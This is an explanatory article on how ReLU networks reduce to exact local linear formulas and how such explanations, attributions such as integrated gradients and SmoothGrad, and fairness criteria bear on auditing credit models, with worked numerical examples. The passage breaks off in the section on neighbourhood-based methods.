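# Local linear explanations of neural network predictions and their use in attribution and fairness auditing

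## What a local linear explanation is and what a fairness audit asks

A local linear explanation is a weighted sum that approximates a complicated prediction model near one particular input. For example, a bank's neural network may use thousands of intermediate calculations to score a loan applicant. For that applicant and others with very similar details, a rule such as "ten points up for each extra $10,000 of income, ten points down for each extra $10,000 of debt" may give the same or nearly the same score. Many people read the weights in such a rule as the reasons for the prediction. The weights particularly interest auditors, because a nonzero weight on sex or race looks like evidence of discrimination, and a weight of zero looks like evidence that there is none.

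### Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

A feedforward neural network passes a list of input numbers through layers of units to produce an output. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its *weights*, sums the products and adds a constant, called a bias (unrelated to unfairness). In the hidden layers, those between input and output, the result then goes through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, *z*), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and constants.

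Without the ReLU, extra layers would add nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. All the nonlinearity comes from the ReLUs, each of which either passes its input through unchanged (on) or outputs zero (off). For a fixed set of on and off units, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so it reduces to one linear formula. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) derives that formula for any number of layers.

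A made-up loan score shows how this goes. Let $x_1$ be income and $x_2$ debt, both in units of $10,000, and let $x_3$ be 1 for applicants who live in a certain district and 0 for everyone else. The network has two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 + 2x_3 - 3)$$

$$\text{score} = 40 + 10h_1 - 5h_2$$

Take an applicant with an income of $60,000 and a debt of $20,000 who lives outside the district. The first unit receives 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 and passes it on. The second receives 2 + 0 − 3 = −1 and gives zero. The score is 70. The *activation pattern*, the list of which hidden units are on and which are off, is (1, 0). Substituting the first unit's sum into the score gives 30 + 10$x_1$ − 10$x_2$, and this holds for every applicant with the same pattern. The set of all such applicants is a *linear region*. This network has four:

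| Pattern | Condition on $x_1 - x_2$ | Condition on $x_2 + 2x_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | above 1 | at most 3 | 30 + 10$x_1$ − 10$x_2$ |
| (1, 1) | above 1 | above 3 | 45 + 10$x_1$ − 15$x_2$ − 10$x_3$ |
| (0, 1) | at most 1 | above 3 | 55 − 5$x_2$ − 10$x_3$ |
| (0, 0) | at most 1 | at most 3 | 40 |

The score is continuous across a border between regions, but its slopes change there. Each region is convex with flat sides, because every border is where some unit's weighted sum crosses zero. Not every combination of on and off units occurs. Sudjianto and colleagues build a demonstration network with two inputs and six hidden units, which allows 64 combinations in principle, and find 22 on the square of inputs that they plot. A two-unit example in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) illustrates why. One unit can switch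 on only where the other is already on, so one of the four combinations never occurs.

The *gradient* is the list of rates at which the output changes as each input changes by a very small amount. Inside a linear region, it is the list of coefficients, here (10, −10, 0). A network with several outputs has one gradient for each, and together they form a table called the *Jacobian*. Sattelberg and colleagues point out that this makes the coefficients easy to get, since standard software already computes gradients and nobody has to enumerate the regions first.

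The coefficients leave out the constant (30 for this applicant). *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) emphasises this omission because a linear model of *D* features has *D* + 1 parameters, so *D* scores cannot summarise even a linear model. Many classifiers also put the final score through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Only the score before that step is exactly linear within a region, so the probability is curved even there.

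### Three questions a person may put to an explanation

A *feature attribution* gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) defines it in roughly these words. Most of the difficulty comes from the word "contribution", which can refer to the answer to at least three different questions.

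*What would happen if this feature changed slightly?* The gradient answers this by definition. Another $1,000 of debt costs the applicant above one point.

*What would happen if it changed a lot?* Suppose the debt doubles to $40,000. The gradient predicts a fall of 20 points, to 50, but the real score is 45 because the second unit switches on once the debt passes $30,000. The district is a worse case. Its coefficient for this applicant is 0, but moving into the district lowers the score by five points. An applicant either lives in the district or doesn't, so the effect of a slight change in this feature has no meaning for any real applicant. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) illustrates the same problem with a function that climbs from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, although the only feature produced the whole rise. The paper proposes measuring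 against a *baseline*, a reference input such as all zeros.

Small and large changes to the inputs can give opposite rankings of their importance, even when the model is linear. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, capital after ten years is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. An extra dollar adds $1.05 to the final capital if it goes into the first investment and $10 if it goes into the second. But with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. Both rankings are correct, but one is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar and the other for explaining where the final capital came from.

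People who use attributions often want to know how a large change in the input would affect the prediction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes two common uses. One is *recourse*, which means working out what a rejected applicant should change to be accepted. The other is finding spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that a diagnostic model should ignore. The paper warns that a change recommended on the basis of a gradient may move the applicant outside the neighbourhood where the gradient approximates the model well.

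*What does the model rely on in general?* This is a question about a population, and no single applicant's coefficients settle it. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, answer it with a ratio that they name *model reliance*:

$$MR = \frac{\text{expected loss with the feature scrambled}}{\text{expected loss with the feature intact}}$$

Loss here means prediction error, and scrambling means giving each person the feature value of another person chosen at random. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the error. In the toy network, the district never changes the score of anyone with a debt of $10,000 or less. A lender whose applicants all owe that little would therefore measure a reliance of exactly 1 on the district, while a lender whose applicants owe more might measure a different reliance with the same weights.

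Fisher and colleagues applied the idea to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores US defendants for their risk of reoffending. They could not inspect it, so they studied a whole class of substitute models that predict its scores well, and concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies are probably not the dominant factors. They state that this conclusion assumes at least one of the good substitutes relies on those features as much as COMPAS does.

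### What counts as unfair

A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which decisions should not unfairly depend:

$$A \in \{a, b\}$$

Which attributes deserve protection is a legal and moral choice, and the mathematics takes it as given. The obvious safeguard is to withhold *A* from the model. It fails because of *proxies*. A proxy is a permitted feature $X_j$ that carries information about the protected attribute:

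$$P(A = a \mid X_j = x) \neq P(A = a) \ \text{ for some } x$$

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) gives height and zip code as examples of predictors that can depend on protected attributes, and notes that even a reasonable-looking predictor such as study time can. The district in the toy network could easily depend on them too.

Three criteria of fairness matter for what follows. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the decision, with 1 for approval. *Statistical parity*, also known as demographic parity, requires that favourable decisions be equally frequent in every protected group:

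$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = a) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = b)$$

*Individual fairness*, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed in *Fairness Through Awareness*, requires that similar people receive similar predictions:

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \leq d(x, y)$$

Here *d* measures how different two people are for the task at hand, *M*(*x*) is the spread of outcomes that the classifier gives to person *x*, and *D* measures how far apart two such spreads lie. *Counterfactual fairness*, from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, requires that a person's prediction be the same had their protected attribute, and whatever it causes, been different:

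$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = 1 \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = 1 \mid x, a)$$

The person's actual features are *x* and their attribute is *a*. The subscript *a*′ means that the attribute is set to *a*′ and whatever it affects changes accordingly, while unobserved background factors stay the same.

Checking these criteria requires very different information. Statistical parity requires only decisions and group labels, but it is easy to satisfy in bad faith. Dwork and colleagues describe a business that meets its quota by deliberately picking the wrong members of a group. Individual fairness requires an agreed measure of similarity between people, which Dwork and colleagues admit is among the hardest parts of their proposal to obtain. This criterion is related to gradients, because limiting how much outcomes can differ between similar people limits the model's slope. Counterfactual fairness requires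 a causal model of how the protected attribute affects the other variables.

Kusner and colleagues give a counterintuitive example in which a non-zero coefficient on race removes unfairness. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, and members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer who prices by car colour and ignores race overcharges members of that race. In a linear model, adding race alongside colour makes the price counterfactually fair, because aggressiveness can be recovered from the two together but not from either alone.

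Some researchers want audits to cover the explanations as well as the decisions. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. Both get the loan, so the outcomes look fair, but the explanations show a heavier penalty for debt for one applicant and a bigger reward for income for the other.

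### What an auditor can see

An audit is a systematic evaluation against criteria fixed in advance. The auditor may be an employee of the company, an outsider the company hired, or a third party it did not hire, such as a regulator or a journalist. Cen and Alur (2024) draw these distinctions in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* and list laws that require audits. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias before first use and every year afterwards.

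With *decisions only*, the auditor submits profiles and records approvals and refusals. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, work through a credit audit of this kind. The regulator tolerates some gap δ in approval rates, and after each query the auditor decides whether the evidence suffices to certify the lender, to report a violation or to go on:

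$$H_0: |p_a - p_b| \leq \delta \quad \text{against} \quad H_1: |p_a - p_b| > \delta$$

Audits of lenders close to the tolerance often end as inconclusive before the queries run out. Numerical scores sometimes shorten the audit a great deal, but they help little near the threshold, and a gap in average scores is not quite the same as a gap in approvals. Scores also let an auditor estimate a gradient by changing one input slightly and measuring how the output changes, which is seldom possible with yes-or-no decisions because such a small change rarely flips them.

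With *decisions and explanations*, each answer comes with a stated reason. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) treats this reason as a pair $(R_x, g_x)$, where $R_x$ is a region around the person and $g_x$ is a simple classifier that is supposed to imitate the real one there. Explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries an audit needs. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor checking whether one feature, such as zip code, ever changes a decision. Without explanations, the auditor can query random pairs of profiles that differ only in zip code, but may need a great many. If the model is linear and the company supplies the nearest profile with the opposite decision, one query is enough, because the two profiles have the same zip code exactly when the model's weight on zip code is zero. This assumes that the company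 is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), which concerns language models that platforms use as classifiers, does not make that assumption. Its auditor trusts only the answers to queries and disregards anything else the platform supplies.

With access to *the weights*, the auditor can compute activation patterns, regions and gradients directly. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) also place gradients at this level of access, and describe an arrangement in which the auditor may run any computation on the model but cannot copy it. They argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. Cen and Alur think every auditor should have at least query access, but that full access is often unnecessary.

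### The main views and where they divide

Sudjianto and colleagues argue that a ReLU network's own linear pieces explain it, since within each region the linear formula is exactly the function the network computes. Others prefer to fit a simple model over a wider neighbourhood, as LIME and SHAP do in different ways. A third group uses the activation pattern, which links a prediction both to input features and to the training examples that activate the same units. Sceptics, including Bilodeau and colleagues, argue that widely used attributions can be no better than guessing at how a model responds when its inputs change. Some fairness auditors measure the gradient with respect to protected or related features and treat a steep slope as a warning. Others change the attribute directly and compare the outputs, or try to prove that no pair of similar people gets different treatment.

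They divide on three questions:

1. How large are the linear regions? A formula that is exact for one applicant and nobody else explains very little.
2. Does a coefficient on a protected attribute measure dependence on it? The district with a coefficient of zero and the red cars both give grounds for doubt.
3. Can an outsider check an explanation, when the company that supplies it also controls the model and may have reasons to make it look good?

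## The case that a network's own linear pieces explain it exactly

Many explanation methods build a simpler model that imitates the network and then explain that model, usually with no guarantee that it agrees with the network. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, argue that explaining a ReLU network doesn't require a separate model, because the network already consists of simple ones. Their method, OpenBox, finds the linear formula that the network applies to an input and presents its coefficients as the explanation. Sudjianto and colleagues, two of them at the bank Wells Fargo, built a toolkit called Aletheia on the same idea and tried it on mortgage lending.

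### From layers to one linear formula

Collect the first hidden layer's weights in a matrix $W_1$, with one row per unit, and its biases in a list $b_1$. Before the ReLU, the units hold the numbers $W_1x + b_1$. For a given input $x$, the ReLU then has the same effect as multiplying by a diagonal matrix $D_1$, which has a 1 on its diagonal for each unit that is on and zeros everywhere else:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; W_1x + b_1) = D_1(W_1x + b_1)$$

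The second hidden layer treats $h_1$ the way the first treated $x$:

$$h_2 = D_2(W_2h_1 + b_2) = D_2W_2D_1W_1x + D_2W_2D_1b_1 + D_2b_2$$

The output layer has no ReLU. It multiplies by its weights $W_3$ and adds its bias $b_3$. Everything that multiplies $x$ goes into the coefficients, and everything else into the constant:

$$\text{output} = \underbrace{W_3D_2W_2D_1W_1}_{\text{coefficients}}\,x \;+\; \underbrace{W_3D_2W_2D_1b_1 + W_3D_2b_2 + b_3}_{\text{constant}}$$

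Each further layer adds one more $D$ and one more $W$ to the product, and *AffineLens* (2026) gives a proof for any number of layers. Every step is exact, and the matrices $D$ are the same for every input with the same activation pattern.

Chu and colleagues derive the formula for any activation function made of straight pieces. Some variants of the ReLU multiply negative numbers by a small slope instead of zero, and that slope replaces the zeros on the diagonal of $D$. Sattelberg and colleagues add that the pooling layers of image networks, which replace a patch of values by its maximum or average, also fit the scheme. Smooth activation functions do not fit it, and transformers, the networks behind language models, would need further work to fit.

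The calculation needs only one ordinary run of the network, to show which units are on, and a few matrix multiplications. A network may have an enormous number of regions, but OpenBox and Aletheia compute formulas only for the regions that contain actual data.

### A network with two hidden units

Take a network with two inputs and one hidden layer:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 2)$$

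$$\text{output} = 2h_1 - 3h_2 + 1$$

In matrix form, $W_1$ has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), $b_1$ is (0, −2), the output weights are (2, −3), and the output bias is 1.

At the input (2, 1), both units receive 1, so both are on and $D_1$ changes nothing. The coefficient on $x_1$ is 2·1 − 3·1 = −1, and the coefficient on $x_2$ is 2·(−1) − 3·1 = −5. The constant is 2·0 + (−3)·(−2) + 1 = 7. At (1, 0.5), the first unit receives 0.5 and the second −0.5, so $D_1$ sets the second unit's row to zero and only the first unit contributes.

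| Input | Pattern | Local linear model | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | −$x_1$ − 5$x_2$ + 7 | 0 |
| (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 2$x_1$ − 2$x_2$ + 1 | 2 |

The coefficient on $x_1$ is correctly given as 2 at one input and −1 at the other. In both regions, raising $x_1$ by 1 adds 2 to the output through the first unit, but where the second unit is also on, that unit subtracts 3. If $x_1$ were an applicant's age, being slightly older would help one person and hurt the other, and an auditor who looked at only one of them would get the wrong idea about the model. A single linear model fitted to everybody would average the two effects and might show hardly any effect of age.

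### How to read off the borders of a region

The formula is of little use unless we know which inputs it applies to, and the same algebra identifies them. A first-layer ReLU unit is on when its weighted sum is above zero, which is a linear inequality in the inputs. For a unit in a later layer, once the on and off states of all earlier units are fixed, multiplying the matrices up to that layer gives its weighted sum as a linear formula in the original inputs. The condition for that unit to be on or off is therefore also a linear inequality. The region where the formula applies is the set of inputs that satisfy all these inequalities, one per hidden unit.

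Each inequality restricts inputs to one side of a flat surface. The inputs that satisfy every inequality form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents that may extend forever in some directions. Because the region is convex, if two applicants lie in it, so does every profile on the straight line between them, and the same coefficients apply to all of them.

For the input (2, 1), the inequalities are $x_1 - x_2 > 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 > 2$, which describe a wedge with its corner at (1, 1). If we start at (1, 0.5) and raise only $x_1$, we enter the wedge at $x_1 = 1.5$. At that point the formula from one side gives 1.5·2 − 0.5·2 + 1 = 3, and the formula from the other gives −1.5 − 2.5 + 7 = 3.

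In deeper networks, each layer can further divide the regions made by earlier layers. The 22-region demonstration network of Sudjianto and colleagues has two units in the first hidden layer and four in the second. The first two units divide the square of inputs into quarters. The second-layer units cut the quarter where both first-layer units are on into 11 parts, and the two quarters where only one is on into five each. In the last quarter both first-layer units are off, so the output is constant and the quarter stays whole. In the input space, a second-layer unit's border is a line that bends wherever it crosses a first-layer border, as Sattelberg and colleagues show in pictures.

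Many of the inequalities are redundant because their surfaces never touch the region. Chu and colleagues remove these and use the rest as a second half of the explanation. The coefficients of the local formula explain the prediction, and the coefficients of the borders explain why that formula applies to this input. Users of coefficients tend to forget this second half, although it may matter more than the first for an applicant near a border.

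### OpenBox against LIME

Chu and colleagues require an explanation to be *exact*, meaning that the model behind it is mathematically equivalent to the network, and *consistent*, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations.

One experiment compared OpenBox with LIME, which makes random changes to an input, records the network's outputs and fits a small linear model to them. The data were greyscale images of clothing, 784 pixels each. One network with ten hidden units learned to tell ankle boots from bags, and another of the same size learned to tell coats from pullovers, each from 8,000 training images. LIME was too slow to process all the test images in 24 hours, so the comparison used a random 600 from each pair of classes.

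To check exactness, they compared the probability that each explanation implied with the network's own. OpenBox matched the network on every picture. LIME was somewhat off on boots and bags and far off on coats and pullovers, and some of the probabilities it implied fell below 0 or above 1. To check consistency, they measured the cosine similarity between the coefficients for each picture and those for its nearest neighbour, which is 1 when the two lists are proportional. OpenBox scored exactly 1 on about half of the pictures, because those pictures lay in the same region as their neighbours. LIME's similarities were clearly lower.

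They also set the pixels with the largest coefficients to zero. Doing this with OpenBox's coefficients changed the network's predicted probabilities more on average, and changed the predicted class of more images, than doing it with LIME's.

The exactness result was almost certain, since OpenBox's formula is the network's own function at that input, so it only confirms that the code works. The pixel test is better evidence, because zeroing a pixel can be a large change and no theorem guarantees that the formula will still hold afterward. But the networks were tiny, and in the versions tested this way, a single region contained more than 98% of the training pictures, so the same formula would hold after most changes. The test can't show how well OpenBox would work on a network whose regions each contain only a handful of examples.

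Consistency is also weaker than its definition suggests, because Chu and colleagues prove only that all inputs in the same region get the same explanation. Two nearly identical inputs on either side of a border can get quite different ones. In the two-unit network, an input just below the line $x_1 + x_2 = 2$ has the coefficients (2, −2) and one just above it has (−1, −5), with a cosine similarity of about 0.55. A defender of the method would reply that the network really does respond differently on the two sides, so an explanation that changed smoothly would be wrong about at least one of them. That is fair, but accepting it means giving up consistency wherever it conflicts with exactness.

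An exact formula can still be hard to read. On coats and pullovers, the network classified 86.8% of the test pictures correctly, against 83.9% for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. But the network's coefficients looked cluttered, while those of the regression showed a recognisable collar and shoulders. Chu and colleagues got clearer coefficients by training another network under constraints that keep its weights non-negative and mostly zero. It reached 86.7%, and its coefficients showed the coat's collar and the pullover's shoulders. They then used these coefficients to examine mistakes. One misclassified coat, for example, had a scattered mosaic pattern that matched more of the pullover features than the coat features.

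### Reading a credit model

Reviewers at regulated lenders check that each variable in a credit model acts in the expected direction, so that a worse credit score, for instance, raises the predicted risk of default. With a regression, they look at the signs of the coefficients. Sudjianto and colleagues say that the lack of such a check has been a major obstacle to using neural networks in credit risk, and that local linear models provide one. This is probably the best practical argument for the view, because reviewers can keep their existing habits and statistical tools.

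Aletheia has plots that show a network's many local models together. Its *local linear profile plot* takes one feature and draws a short line for each region. The line's slope is the feature's coefficient in that region, and its length covers the range of the feature's values among the region's training examples. If all the lines rise, the feature's effect has a constant direction, but if they cross, the effect depends on the region. A *parallel coordinate plot* gives every feature its own vertical axis and draws each region's coefficients as a line across the axes. If a feature's coefficients are large but of both signs, either its own effect is curved or it interacts with other features.

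For a single ranking, Sudjianto and colleagues define the *joint importance* of feature $j$:

$$JI(x_j) = \frac{\sum_P n_P\, w_{P,j}^2}{\sum_P n_P \left(c_P^2 + \sum_k w_{P,k}^2\right)}$$

Here $n_P$ is the number of training examples in region $P$, $w_{P,j}$ is the feature's coefficient there and $c_P$ is the region's constant, which gets its own share. If the training data for the two-unit network are split evenly between the two regions in the table above, $x_1$ gets 5/84, $x_2$ gets 29/84 and the constant gets 50/84. Squaring stops effects of opposite sign from cancelling, but it also hides that the effect of $x_1$ changes direction. The measure also depends on units. Recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its coefficient by a thousand and the square by a million, so the ranking is meaningful only if all the features are on a common scale.

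The lending dataset originally had a million mortgages, about 1% of them in default, and 55 predictors. Sudjianto and colleagues altered the data for confidentiality and balanced the sample so that half of the loans were defaults. The network had two hidden layers of five units each, and the training loans fell into 62 regions. The two most important variables were the FICO score, a standard US credit score, and the forecast ratio of the loan to the house's value. A higher credit score lowered the predicted risk and a higher ratio raised it, as lenders would expect.

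They then merged neighbouring regions with similar coefficients until three were left, and fitted a new logistic regression to the loans in each. The three models together did slightly better on test data than the network. Their AUC, the chance that a random defaulter gets a higher risk score than a random non-defaulter, was 0.8388 against 0.8316. The segments also made sense to a lender:

| Segment | Loans in sample | Share in default | Variable that stands out |
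|---|---|---|---|
| Middling credit | 5,602 | 46% | Credit score and loan-to-value ratio |
| Weak credit | 747 | 90% | Whether the borrower is already behind on payments |
| Strong credit | 219 | 15% | Whether the loan predates the financial crisis |

One variable, the length of time over which the model predicts, had coefficients of opposite sign in the weak and strong segments. Weak borrowers become less likely to default the longer they go without defaulting, while strong borrowers become more likely to. Sudjianto and colleagues consider this consistent with credit theory. A single regression for all borrowers could have shown it only if someone had thought to add the interaction by hand.

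In another example, which used FICO's data on home equity credit, merging left a single region. They concluded that the network was needlessly complicated and that a logistic regression would be enough.

The merged regressions are fitted to the loan data and not derived from the network's weights, so they no longer reproduce the network. If a bank keeps using the network but shows reviewers the three regressions, it is explaining an approximation of its model. If it adopts the three regressions as its model, the explanation is exact again, and the network only determines the segments. Sudjianto and colleagues use the network this way, to assign each loan to a segment. They also compute p-values and confidence intervals for the merged models. These calculations treat the borders between segments as fixed, although the same data helped to draw them, so the p-values are probably too small and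 the intervals too narrow.

None of the main variables they list is a protected attribute. A reviewer could apply the same check to one by plotting its coefficient in every region and looking for places where it has a sign it shouldn't, but this might not detect discrimination.

### Where does the constant go?

People often multiply each coefficient by the input's value to get a contribution in points. For the two-unit network at (2, 1), this gives −2 for $x_1$ and −5 for $x_2$. These add up to −7, but the output is 0 because it also includes the constant, which is 7.

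This hardly matters in an ordinary regression, because everyone has the same constant and it cancels when two people are compared. In a ReLU network the constant changes from region to region, and here it is 7 in one and 1 in the other. Of the 7, 1 is the output bias and 6 is the second unit's bias of −2 times its output weight of −3, which is added only when that unit is on. The features therefore also affect the constant by switching units on and off, and the coefficients don't include that effect.

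*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* proves that no list of feature scores can, in general, meet two reasonable demands at once. *Weak dependence* requires the scores to stay the same throughout a linear region, since the network's formula does. *Completeness* requires that the scores and the input be enough to recover the output. The formula's coefficients satisfy weak dependence but not completeness.

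*Integrated gradients*, the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proposes, makes the opposite choice. It moves in a straight line from a baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance that each feature has travelled. The scores then add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), where the two-unit network gives 1, the results are:

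| Input | Output | Coefficient × input, for $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Integrated gradients, for $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0 | −2, −5 | 2, −3 |
| (4, 2) | −7 | −4, −10 | 0, −8 |
| (8, 4) | −21 | −8, −20 | −4, −18 |

All three inputs lie in the same region, where the network's output is −$x_1$ − 5$x_2$ + 7. Yet integrated gradients give $x_1$ a positive attribution at the first input, zero at the second and a negative one at the third, because different shares of the path from the baseline run through the neighbouring region. At (2, 1), neither the attribution of +2 nor the coefficient of −1 is wrong, since the attribution describes the whole move from the baseline and the coefficient describes a small change in $x_1$.

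*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* avoids the conflict by scoring the biases as well as the features. At (2, 1), the features get −2 and −5, the second unit's bias gets 6 and the output bias gets 1, which add up to 0. For images, the scores can be viewed as maps. For a loan applicant they are less satisfying, since few would accept "hidden unit 2, plus six points" as a reason. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that the published implementation leaves out some of the bias terms and rescales the maps, so even for images the sum is no longer exact in practice.

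Two other ways of handling the constant make the contributions add up to the prediction, but they assign part of it to something that isn't a feature. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) adds an extra input that always equals 1, so that the constant becomes that input's coefficient. *Playing the network backward* (2026) divides a prediction among the routes from inputs to output and gives each bias a short route of its own.

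The alternative is to build networks without biases, so that the constant is zero everywhere and the products of coefficient and input sum exactly to the output. According to *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026), Hesse and colleagues proved that such networks allow a principled attribution in one forward and one backward pass, but the result relies on a zero baseline and does not carry over to networks with biases. Removing biases also severely restricts what a ReLU network can compute, because doubling every input then always doubles the output, and a lender has no reason to want a score with that property.

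### Attribution from first principles

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that the scores cannot add up to the output without a baseline. If a model always outputs 5, no feature affects the output, so every feature should get a score of zero, and the scores add up to 0 instead of 5.

They also ask how much choice of method the usual requirements leave once there is a baseline. The requirements are that the scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline, that a feature with no effect scores zero, and that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. For a smooth model, any method that meets these requirements and a further stability condition gives each feature a score equal to its gradient times its distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. The more the model can curve, the larger the remainder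 can be. A purely linear model has no remainder, so all these methods give the same scores.

They extend the result to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks and letting the smoothed network approach the original. But the closer it gets, the more sharply it curves near the kinks, so the bound on the remainder grows until it is uninformative. The table above shows how much the two methods can differ. At (2, 1), the difference from the baseline is just the input, and the methods give $x_1$ different signs.

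Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the usual requirements are too restrictive, and they drop the demand that scores add up. They start instead from the simplest possible model, which outputs 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. One first decides what score each feature should get for such a box. Since sums of boxes can approximate any continuous model, that decision settles the scores for all of them. The result is always a weighted average or sum of the model's outputs, and choosing an attribution method comes down to choosing the weights. For a ReLU network this takes a neat form:

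$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_P \mu_{j,x}(P)\,\left(w_P \cdot m_P + c_P\right)$$

Here $\mu_{j,x}(P)$ is the weight of region $P$ for feature $j$, and $m_P$ is the region's centre of mass under those weights. The bracket is the local linear model's output at that centre, including the constant term, so there is no remainder to assign.

With one natural choice of weights, a feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the others range evenly from 0 to 1. For the two-unit network at (1, 0.5), $x_1$ scores 2 and $x_2$ scores 1.25. The average output over all inputs is about 1.33, so having $x_1$ at 1 goes with a high output and having $x_2$ at 0.5 goes with a slightly low one. The local coefficients, 2 and −2, instead measure how the output responds to small changes in each feature. The new scores draw on every region that carries weight, so they describe how the network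 treats a population of inputs and not only the people close to one applicant. They are hard to compute exactly when there are many regions, so the software that Taimeskhanov and Garreau provide approximates them in a well-understood way, using random sampling or a grid of points.

### What-if questions with exact answers

Other recent work also uses only the linear region containing the input. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) keeps only the units that are active for an input and uses the resulting linear model in place of the network because it is easier to work with. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) builds its linear models from chosen subsets of the hidden units, so one input can have several explanations.

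Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, emphasise what-if questions. Their method, Re3, computes the local formula for each input, so a developer can change a feature and calculate the new output from it. They say Re3 has an advantage over OpenBox because it doesn't go through every region of the network, but neither does OpenBox.

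Barua and colleagues' more useful addition is a safety margin, the distance from an input to the nearest border. They divide the absolute value of each hidden unit's weighted sum by the Euclidean length of its weight vector, then take the smallest result over all units. At (2, 1) in the two-unit network, both units give 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the linear formula stays exact for any smaller change to the input, in any direction. For units in later layers, the margin formula as printed uses weights on the previous layer's outputs, not the original inputs, so the margins for deeper networks are best taken as rough.

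They tried this on the Iris data, a set of flower measurements, with each measurement rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. In a network with three hidden layers, the median margin for the test flowers was 0.109. Only 6.7% of the flowers had a margin above 0.5, so a change of half a standard deviation could move nearly all of them into a region with a different formula.

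## The case for fitting a linear model over a neighbourhood

The exact linear formula for a loan applicant may no longer hold after a raise of a few thousand dollars, although the applicant probably wants to know about changes of that size. The alternative is to choose a *neighbourhood*, a set or distribution of inputs around the applicant, and fit a linear model that approximates the network's behaviour across all of it. People who favour this approach think a rough description of changes that matter to the applicant is more useful than an exact formula that holds only for negligible ones.

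### Averaging the slope

The gradient of an image classifier gives a slope for every pixel, and a picture of those slopes usually looks noisy, with only a rough outline of the object. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggested that much of the noise comes from slopes that change sharply over tiny distances. They moved a photograph in small steps towards a slightly altered copy that looks the same to a human, and recorded the slopes for one pixel at each step. The network classified every image correctly, but the slopes changed a lot. They pointed out that nothing in ordinary training makes slopes vary smoothly.

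Their remedy is to make *n* copies of the input, add random Gaussian noise to each, and average the gradients:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \xi_i), \qquad \xi_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The standard deviation σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. In the SmoothGrad experiments on photographs, the sensitivity maps were clearest with σ at 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and changed little beyond 50 noisy copies.

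The smallest possible example is a single ReLU, *f*(*x*) = max(0, *x*), at the input *x* = 0.1. The slope there is 1. But the function is flat to the left of zero, which is only 0.1 away. A noisy copy has slope 1 if it lands above zero and slope 0 if it lands below, so the average slope is just the share of copies that land above zero:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Average slope at *x* = 0.1 |
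|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.50 |

For someone who can change *x* by 0.05 at most, the right slope is 1. For someone considering changes of several units in either direction, one half is the better single number, although it describes neither direction well, because the slope is 1 for large increases and close to 0 for large decreases.

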